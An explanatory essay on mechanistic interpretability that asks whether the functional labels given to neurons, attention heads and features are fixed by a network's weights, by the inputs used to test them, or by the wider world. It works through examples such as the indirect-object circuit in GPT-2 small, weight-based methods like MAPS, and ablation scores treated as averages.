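# Whether the labels interpretability gives to parts of a neural network depend on the weights or on the inputs

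## How parts of a neural network get their labels

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers in one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, pick out a part of a trained network and try to say in a few words what it does, such as "detects dates" for one neuron or "copies names" for another part. This description is a functional label, and the part it describes, whatever its size, is a component.

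A label is a claim, so it can be wrong, but it is harder to say what would make it right. That might depend on the network's internal numbers alone, on those numbers and the text that researchers ran through the network, or on both of these and the world the text describes.

### Weights, activations and directions

A trained network contains two kinds of numbers. Its weights, or parameters, are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input.

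Mechanistic interpretability began with the study of weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah and a series of posts on image models, which began in 2020 with an attempt to explain neurons "in terms of their weights". A year later, researchers at Anthropic compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The term has since come to cover almost any study of a model's internals, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that most of the work now describes activations, with little attention to how the weights produce them.

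A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

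Two kinds of components add to the stream: attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it divides its attention among the tokens so far, transforms the stream's contents at those tokens, and adds the results to the stream in proportion to each token's share. Separate weight matrices determine how the head divides its attention and what it adds. Neurons, which are in blocks between the attention layers, work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

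Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. These directions would be nearly at right angles, and any single neuron would take part in many of them. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each concept its own. Even so, the hypothesis has led much current work to label directions instead of neurons. Researchers often call these directions features, and measure how active a feature is by how far the activation vector points along it.

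### Four things a label can claim

A response label, such as "detects dates", describes which inputs make a component active. An effect label describes what the component changes in the output, and "copies names" is at least partly a label of this kind.

The inputs that activate a feature do not always indicate how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When the researchers amplified it, the model's output turned to war. Trade wars and bidding wars connect the two subjects, but the effect would be hard to predict from the response. The researchers then compared a response description with an effect description for each of 100 features in Gemma 2, a small Google model. The descriptions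 matched in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. The rest split evenly between pairs that complemented each other, as with business and war, and pairs in which the effect was a broader concept than the response. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed the researchers' tests, so careless labelling does not explain the mismatches.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used a stricter measure and found a sharper split between what features respond to and what they do. They took the words that a feature's direction points to in the model's vocabulary, then measured whether the feature is active on those words (response) and whether amplifying it makes the model produce them (effect). Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers mostly scored on response, and those in the last third mostly on effect. One early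 feature is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it does not make the model write about primary things. When amplified enough, it makes the model write "school school school", as though the last word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" scores low on response and high on effect, and amplifying it by the right amount makes the model mention hair in otherwise fluent sentences. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, which may only be because single words describe them poorly.

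A role label describes the step of an algorithm that a component carries out, for example "marks the name that has already occurred, so that later components can avoid it". A component can have such a label only if other components carry out the algorithm's other steps.

Another kind of label, the content label, names what a component represents in the world. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related matters when someone manipulates it. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. That conclusion goes a step beyond the evidence, because the neuron's response and effect both concern text, while blue is a colour.

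### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest evidence for a label is a list of the passages that activate a component most strongly. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how active the component is at every token, and reads the top passages. If they are all dates, the label is "dates". Sharkey and colleagues warn that such a list shows only a correlation, that readers tend to find their own concepts in it, and that even arbitrarily chosen directions often produce a plausible list. The method depends entirely on data, so a component that never becomes active on the chosen text gets no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied features that a public catalogue listed as "dead" because they had never become active on its text. Using prompts built from the words these features promote, they activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the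 neuron blocks.

Because a model can have millions of features, researchers now use another language model to write each description from the feature's top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested such descriptions in two ways. In the first test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. The second test measured the feature's effects on output. A judge model read three batches of text, one written while the feature was turned up and the others while random features were, and had to pick the batch that fitted the description. Descriptions based on top examples did better on the first test and worse on the second than descriptions based on the feature's outputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*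 (2024) reports a feature that the usual procedure cannot describe, because it makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Automated description needs as much data as manual description, unless the explaining model works from the feature's effects.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, collects inputs, marks each for whether the concept is present, and trains a small classifier to predict the marks from the model's activations. If the classifier is linear, it identifies a direction in the activations, and the researcher names that direction after the concept. A probe therefore needs labelled data and can find only what somebody thought to look for. It also shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use.

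A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes the directions without any list of concepts. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list of strengths z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions d with those strengths:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The result is a dictionary of directions, often with many times more entries than the vector has components, and these directions tend to be less polysemantic than neurons. Training an SAE uses data to find the directions but does not label them, so most pipelines use data again for labelling.

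The methods described so far only observe a component. To learn how it affects the output, researchers intervene. In an ablation, they replace the component's contribution with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure how much worse the model does. They have to choose inputs to run the model on, and often a further set to compute the average from, and the score varies with both choices.

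Activation patching is more selective. Sharkey and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The model runs on both, then runs on the French prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Italian run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the prompts. Patching can't detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. It can therefore work with only two inputs, but what it can detect depends on which two are chosen.

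Steering means turning a feature up and letting the model write. It needs very little data. Arad and colleagues, for example, score a feature's effect from a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". When they discarded features with low effect scores, steering with SAEs worked two to three times better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

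Finally, researchers can derive labels from the weights. They take the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token and apply it to a feature's direction or a neuron's output weights. The tokens with the highest scores suggest an effect label. This method, called the logit lens, needs only one matrix multiplication and no input text, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out. However, it captures only the direct effect on the output, leaving out whatever later components do with the signal, and it can describe a component only in words from the vocabulary. It also works less well in early layers.

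### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) combined these methods to find what became one of the standard examples of a labelled circuit, a subset of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and on 100,000 sentences of this kind the model gave a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject (here "John") 99.3% of the time. The task can be done by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains, and Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the heads do roughly this.

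The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the final prediction with what it would have sent on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, none repeated. Replacing the output of three heads in layers 9 and 10 hurt the prediction most. These heads attend from the last word mainly to the indirect object, and the researchers hypothesized that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this using the weights, they passed the internal representations of names through the matrix that determines what each head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They labeled these three heads "Name Mover Heads".

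Next they asked which heads influence where the Name Movers attend, and then which heads influence those, until they had seven groups.

| Heads | What they do on these sentences | Further evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output | Weights copy names in general |
| Negative Name Mover | Write against the name they attend to | Weights do the reverse of copying |
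| S-Inhibition | Steer the Name Movers away from the subject (S) | Altered versions of the same sentences |
| Duplicate Token | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Same pattern on random tokens |
| Previous Token | Pass information about a token to the one after it | Same pattern on random tokens |
| Induction | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first | Continue repeated random sequences |
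| Backup Name Mover | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are gone | Found by ablation on the same sentences |

The researchers did not expect to find the backup group. When they removed all three Name Movers, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because the eight heads in the backup group made up for the loss. That result alone would have suggested that the Name Movers hardly matter.

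All the sentences came from 15 templates, each in two word orders. Wang and colleagues filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, with every entry one token long. In nearly every template, one person gives something to another. The ablations replaced a head's output with its average over versions of the same template with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the remaining heads kept 87% of the gap between the names. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior. The score is good, but when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that produced a difference of 3.09, compared with the full model's gap of 3.56.

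How well the names hold beyond the templates depends on the group of heads. Evidence from weights or random tokens gave some support to "Name Mover" and "Duplicate Token", but "S-Inhibition" hardly makes sense without a sentence that repeats its subject. Wang and colleagues tested prompts slightly outside the templates by adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names repeat. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The Induction Heads could reasonably be named for either of two roles. Their name comes from earlier work on heads that continue a repeated sequence, and they still do that on random tokens, but in this circuit the later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Other researchers have since tried the circuit on different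 prompts, and the task is still used as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### One unit, three labels

GPT-2's heads are too complicated to show cleanly what is at issue. A single neuron will do. Give it two inputs, x1 and x2, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −1:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
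| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is active only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical operation AND. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses this formula to show how a network can compute the AND of two features.

If the same unit is in a network where x2 is always 1, the formula reduces to ReLU(x1), which equals x1 when x1 is 0 or 1. Anybody who studied the unit there would label it "copies x1", and every example from that network would fit the label. In a network where x2 is always 0, the formula becomes ReLU(x1 − 1), which is 0 whether x1 is 0 or 1. The unit has no top-activating examples and ablating it changes nothing, so the natural label is "does nothing".

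A researcher could set x2 by hand and would then see the AND pattern in all three networks. People who agree on that result can still disagree about whether it reveals what the unit was all along or shows what the unit would do in a situation that never arises.

The weights fix h for every pair of inputs, including x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, where h is 1 and the label "AND" is wrong too. So the label depends on the assumption that the inputs are 0 or 1. In a larger network, it may depend on further assumptions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a single layer that computes the AND of every pair among a large number of inputs, provided that only a few inputs are on at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each neuron in this layer connects to a random subset of the inputs, again with a bias of −1, and is active whenever at least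 two of them are on. Such a neuron computes "x1 AND x2" as long as its other inputs are off, but it is just as active for x1 and x7, so it is polysemantic by design. The layer works because few inputs are on at once, which is a property of the input distribution (which inputs occur, and how often) and not of the weights.

The formula also doesn't show what x1 and x2 represent. If x1 is 1 when a door is shut and x2 is 1 when an alarm is set, one might label the unit "house secured", but one couldn't confirm that label from the weights or from any table of zeros and ones.

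There are three views of what determines such a label. The first is that the weights determine it, so the unit is an AND gate in all three networks, whatever values x2 takes. The second is that a label holds only for a given set of inputs, so "copies x1" is the correct label where x2 is always 1. The third is that a label also depends on the world outside the network, because weights and inputs together don't determine what the unit represents without facts about what its inputs stand for and how people trained and use the network.

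## The view that the weights fix the label

A trained network's weights and architecture together "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions", as Atkinson writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024). On this view, the weights are the whole program. Running text through the model shows some of the program's outputs but doesn't change the program, so whatever makes a label true must already be in the weights.

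Part of this view's appeal is that people usually label a component to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, and knowing how the component computes helps with that. If x2 has always been 1, the label "copies x1" for the AND unit fails the first time x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, but the label "AND" is still correct. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* similarly criticizes circuits built from sparse autoencoders for capturing which features influence which others on a particular input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs, or what function produces the dependence.

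The remaining arguments concern the sample of text that researchers choose to run through a model. Two teams using different text could give the same neuron different labels, even though the network hasn't changed. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, add that a sample can miss some of what a head does, and that the examples that activate a head can be misleading. Covering everything the head does might require the whole training corpus, which is often unavailable and takes a lot of compute to run. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, also argue that explanations of image models based on a large image collection inherit the collection's biases. Activations can also contain structure that the model does not use.

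In very small networks, people can work out what a layer computes by reading its weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability* describes a layer that computes x3 AND x6 by giving both inputs a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 everywhere else. A reader can tell what the layer computes without trying an input, because the two columns of the weight matrix match and the bias is negative. The same paper recovers codes of this kind from small networks that learned Boolean formulas by ordinary training, mostly from the signs of the weights.

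### Reading an attention head from its matrices

Attention heads are the part of a language model where this approach has gone furthest, because two fixed matrices describe most of what a head does. Write X for the contents of the residual stream, with one row for each position in the text. The head first computes how each position divides its attention:

A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Here d is the width of the stream, H is the number of heads in the layer, and W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then writes

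Y = A X W_VO

where W_VO is the product of its value and output matrices. W_QK thus settles where the head looks, and W_VO what it writes.

Both formulas still contain X, which comes from the input. To read W_VO without an input, researchers put the model's own vocabulary in its place. The embedding matrix E holds each token's initial vector, one per row, and the unembedding matrix U is the one that the logit lens uses to score next tokens. Multiplying the three gives a table:

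M = E W_VO U

M has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row s and column t measures how strongly the head promotes t when it attends to the bare embedding of s. A head that copies has large entries on the diagonal, and a head that maps countries to capitals has a large entry in the row for France and the column for Paris. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same check on their Name Movers. For a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, M has about 17 billion entries, so the practical difficulty is deciding which parts to look at.

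### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva call their method MAPS, and it deals with the size of the table in two ways. The first begins with a relation, such as country to capital, and a list of token pairs (s, t) that express it. A head's relation score is the share of those pairs for which t is among the k highest entries in row s:

φ(M) = (pairs with t in the top k of row s) / (all pairs)

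For most relations k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger. The test for copying was stricter, with k at 1 or 3. Reversing the sign of the row gives a score for suppression, as in a head that pushes the capital down. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold that Elhelo and Geva chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. This threshold is low enough that a head can qualify as a country-to-capital head while failing on five countries out of six.

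They scored every head in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, on 20 relations covering knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations on words. To check the scores against behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last word into token scores, and recomputed the relation score from these. In one version they forced the head to attend only to the last word, and in the other they left its attention alone.

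With attention fixed on the word, the two scores correlated at between 0.71 and 0.95 across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B for 16 of the 19 relations reported. The exceptions were word to last letter (0.67), product to company (0.46) and work to location (0.44). The table and the running model then differ almost only in the head's input, which is the bare embedding in the table and whatever the stream contains by that layer in the model. The high correlations therefore mean that the embedding is usually a fair stand-in for the stream, which was not obvious beforehand.

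Freeing the attention barely changed the scores for name copying (0.95 both times) or country to capital (0.85 both times). It lowered the scores for other relations, from 0.76 to 0.62 for country to language and from 0.67 to 0.36 for word to last letter.

A correlation could hold even if the model made no use of these heads, so Elhelo and Geva also removed them. For each relation they set to zero the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in most models, and asked questions that need the relation. For comparison they removed equally many random heads, and they tested the loss of the relation heads on other tasks. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

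| Relation | Nothing removed | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

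The country-to-capital result is very clean because the model loses its ability to name capitals but keeps every other ability tested. The result for comparatives is less clean because performance on the other tasks also fell. In the Llama models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both comparisons. These results are evidence about groups of heads and do not show that any single head is labeled correctly.

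The second way into the table needs no list of relations. For each token, Elhelo and Geva compute how much the head stretches or shrinks its embedding:

σ(t) = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the five tokens that the head maps each one to most strongly, and ask GPT-4o whether there is a pattern. The ratio matters because taking the largest entries of M favours tokens with long embeddings, and the two selections hardly overlap. Across the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62%. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the earliest and last ones. One head extends periods of time, from day to month, month to year and year to decade. Others capitalise words or complete fragments such as "inhib". People who checked GPT-4o's answers found that in 80% of cases it had judged correctly whether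 there was a pattern.

MAPS also recovered the Name Movers and their negative counterparts in GPT-2 small. It found 25 other heads there that do similar things and that earlier studies had not reported, along with further operations in the known heads. Someone who thinks the weights fix the label would expect a study of the model on 15 sentence templates to miss such heads and operations.

### What the table leaves out

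The table M treats every head as if its input were bare token embeddings. By the middle of a network, the residual stream contains much other information, and a table of token pairs can't show that a head responds to an idiom or to a position in the text. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limitation and suggest that it explains why MAPS covers early layers poorly. But they found that the scores carry over to names of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was about as high as for single tokens or higher, and in the others it fell by no more than 0.13.

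People also chose the 20 relations, so a head can only get a label that somebody thought of. The salience ratio only partly reduces this problem, because a language model then has to recognise the pattern, and 38% of the heads got no description. Some of those heads may do something regular that has no name.

Context is the more serious problem. If a head's behaviour on "last letter" depends so much on the surrounding text, it seems odd to say that the weights gave it that label. A defender can reply that MAPS covers only half the head. The attention pattern comes from W_QK, which is also made of weights, and the contents of the stream come from applying the weights of earlier layers to the text. The drop from 0.67 to 0.36 does not suggest that anything except the weights determines what the head does with a given sentence. This reply seems right, but it defends only the claim that the weights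 fix everything a head does on every input. MAPS was meant to support the claim that they fix a label of two or three words, which does not follow.

### Directions inside heads and neurons

One response to heads that do several things is to label smaller parts. Gentile and colleagues do this for CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. They use singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

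W_VO = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has a direction u that the head reads, a direction v that it writes, and a strength σ. The heads that Gentile and colleagues studied have 64 pieces each. The directions can be mapped into the space that images share with text, so the researchers can describe each one without using any images. They write it as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large pool, favouring phrases close in meaning to those already picked. One direction in a late layer is described by "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another by "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

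In a footnote they add that a direction's contribution also depends on how well the inputs line up with u and on the attention scores. So these labels describe what a head can write, not how often it writes it or whether it ever does.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take a similar approach to neurons in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They start from a neuron's weight vector and turn it slightly until it points to a small set of tokens as sharply as possible. They record that direction, mask its tokens and repeat, 50 times for each vector. They tested each direction's description much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had, by checking whether sentences written to fit it activate the neuron more than other sentences do. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the directions passed, against 33% to 49% for comparable features from sparse autoencoders. The search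 for directions used no data, but the language model that wrote the descriptions saw each direction's top tokens together with its strongest examples from a corpus of two million tokens. The result therefore supports using weights to find parts worth labelling, but is weaker evidence that weights alone determine the labels.

Other researchers look for better parts by splitting all of a network's parameters into simple pieces, or by training models with few nonzero weights.

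### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, a much less systematic method drew attention, in which researchers print the weights as text and ask a language model what they do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network that plays a video game. Without tools, Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout and put its confidence at 99%. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and the accuracy of both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

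It is unclear how much of the network they had read. The prompt labels each input channel ("agent", "moving objects" and so on), and Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a few lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap from which a person could guess most of the games. Goworek and colleagues explain that if an input cell is never active during training, its weights receive no updates and stay small, so the first layer is close to a record of where things appeared on the board. They trained a network on Whac-A-Mole that ended up using only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed how the games work. For example, it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one that the player avoids. The information was in the weights, but a good part of it was about the training inputs, which is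 in slight tension with the idea that studying weights avoids dependence on data.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran a test that comes closer to labelling components. Kundu trained three small character-level language models on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, then removed the embedding and unembedding matrices so that the files no longer showed which character was which. Claude Opus 5.5 could do arithmetic on the weights but could not run any layer. In all 15 runs, it found the head that continues repeated sequences by forming the query-key and value-output products and checking how heads in different layers combine. Every head it named scored higher on the behavioural measure than every head it left out. It also answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it never identified the Python or the Japanese model. Claude could label a head's role from the weights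 of the middle layers, but could not tell from them what the model had learned to write about.

For the behavioural measure, Kundu ran the models on random characters repeated twice to find which heads continue repeated sequences. When all characters were equally likely, no head in the Japanese or English model reached the threshold, so Kundu drew the characters at their frequencies in the training text instead. Whether those heads counted as copying heads therefore depended on the inputs, even though Claude had picked them out without using any.

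Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested more directly whether the weights reveal names as well as structure. The networks classify small pictures into ten classes, such as ships and dogs, in a standard order. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the group of four outputs at their new positions, but it named the classes by the standard order and was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It had noted this limit in a run on an unmodified network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." The test with moved classes was a single run without tools, and someone who traced the features from the pixels might do better.

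Two other results help show how far the method could go. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten tasks that require reading a network's weights without running it, and the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 0.928 out of 1. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to work out the outputs of toy transformers from their weights. The model reached 99.0% accuracy on networks it had not seen, but only when the computation was broken into explicit steps, so the bottleneck was putting the steps together rather than having the weights.

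Networks that were never trained on data are the easiest to read. Astra wrote a Breakout network weight by weight, and Goworek and colleagues had two models translate it back into a Python program without running it. Both programs gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network was written from a plan, so there was a short description to recover. Even for networks like this, whether the translation is exact can depend on the inputs. Astra's network uses such large weights that its units are always fully on or off, and the translation holds even for boards that could never occur. A network that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote has smaller weights, and its translation into rules is exact only for boards that can arise in a game.

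### From a reading to a proof

If a reading of the weights is correct for all inputs, we should be able to prove something with it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no neurons. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models get 99.92% right on average.

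The researchers worked out what the head does from its matrices. In the query-key table, one component is about 620 times larger than the next, and it tracks the size of the number being attended to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the value-output table, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, except for the smallest numbers. So the head attends to the largest number and copies it.

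To turn this into a proof, they wrote programs that compute, from the weights, an accuracy below which the model cannot fall. Wherever the reading leaves something unexplained, the program assumes the worst value it could take. This is a harsher test than an ordinary ablation. The more of the reading a program uses, the less it has to compute:

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
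|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; runs every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The split into separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | The reading of the head as well | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof relies on how attention combines the tokens' contributions. If the model is right on the relevant sequences made of at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, which cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The sub-cubic proof also treats all sufficiently small numbers together, because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the numbers.

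The fuller reading guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for a model that is right 99.92% of the time. The gap comes from everything that the description "attends to the largest number and copies it" leaves out. Much of that looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but nobody knows a short reason why, and worst-case errors grow quickly as matrices are multiplied. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the guarantee became worthless. They also found that guarantees were tighter in models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely, so the bound can be used to measure how well a label fits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it this way.

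The percentage of sequences a proof covers depends on how likely each sequence is, and Gross and colleagues counted all sequences as equally likely. If users mostly sent sequences from the uncertified part, a guarantee of 95% would not cover most of their inputs. But the weights determine which sequences a proof covers, so only the percentage changes with use.

The AND unit's label is wrong when x1 is 2, so it seems to depend on an assumption about inputs. This view may be able to avoid that assumption for a language model, because the model's vocabulary and maximum input length fix a finite set of possible inputs. The weights of the earlier layers then determine every activation that could reach a given component. If those layers hold x2 at 1 for every possible sequence of tokens, "copies x1" is a correct label on this view too, because the network's weights as a whole make it correct. If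 some possible sequence would change x2 but nobody has typed it yet, the unit is still an AND gate on this view.

This answer makes the label depend on the whole network, so nobody can read it off the component's own matrices. The label also has to hold for every string of tokens, including strings that no one will ever write. Every possible input is a sensible question when the task is to find the largest number, but almost all possible inputs to a language model are nonsense, and on those a component may follow no rule short enough to serve as a label.

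## The view that a label holds only for a given set of inputs

On the second view, a label only has to hold for a given set of inputs, and it is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies that set. For example, "copies x1" is correct for the AND unit on inputs where x2 is always 1, but wrong on inputs where x2 varies.

The main argument for this view is that nearly every test of a label averages over some set of inputs, so a label that passes has passed only for those inputs.

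### Ablation scores as averages

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of removing a component as an expected loss. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be its output when the component's activation is a instead of its usual value. In slightly simplified notation, the effect is

Δ = E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ], with x from D and a from R

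L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E takes the average. D is the input distribution for the task. R is the replacement distribution, from which a is drawn. The value of a is 0 in zero ablation, the component's average over D in mean ablation, and the component's value on another random input from D in resample ablation.

For the AND unit, suppose the network's output is h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), L is the squared error, and x1 is 0 or 1 equally often. Then Δ is the average of (a − h)².

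| Inputs | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 is 0 or 1 at random | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| x2 is always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 is always 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When x2 is random, h is 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so replacing it with 0 raises the loss by 0.25. The mean of h is also 0.25, so mean ablation raises the loss by 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, the variance of h. Resampling raises it by twice the variance. If x2 is 1 with probability p, zero ablation raises the loss by p/2, so the unit's measured importance can be anything from 0 to 0.5 without any change to its weights.

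The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that x2 is always 0 on the task, but the researchers compute the mean on inputs where x2 is random. They then replace an activation that is always 0 with 0.25, which raises the loss by 0.0625, so a unit that is never active on the task seems to matter. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing. Ablation is meant to delete information, but the new value can also insert some, and the rest of the model may respond as if the input had been different.

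In real models, much of what ablations measure is spoofing. Li and Janson tried several ablation methods on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using the two-name sentences of Wang and colleagues. For each component, they also searched for the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They recommend using this constant, a method they call optimal ablation. Researchers then don't have to choose R, but they still have to choose the inputs, because the least damaging constant is the one with the lowest average loss over D.

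The choice of replacement also affects what an ablation measures. Wang and colleagues used template averages, which still contain the information that a name comes next, so their ablations can't find the heads that supply that information. Zero ablation removes it too. Partly for this reason, a circuit's faithfulness score can change a lot with the details of the test.

We can score labels in the same way, by replacing the unit with whatever the label describes and averaging the squared error. For the label "does nothing", the replacement is 0, so zero ablation tests that label. "Copies x1" has an error of 0.25 when x2 is random, 0.5 when x2 is always 0, and 0 when x2 is always 1. "AND" has an error of 0 in all three cases, so the test cannot distinguish it from "copies x1" when x2 is always 1. Someone who thinks the weights fix the label will conclude that the test was too weak. On the view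 that a label holds only for a given set of inputs, both labels are correct for those inputs, and "copies x1" is simpler.

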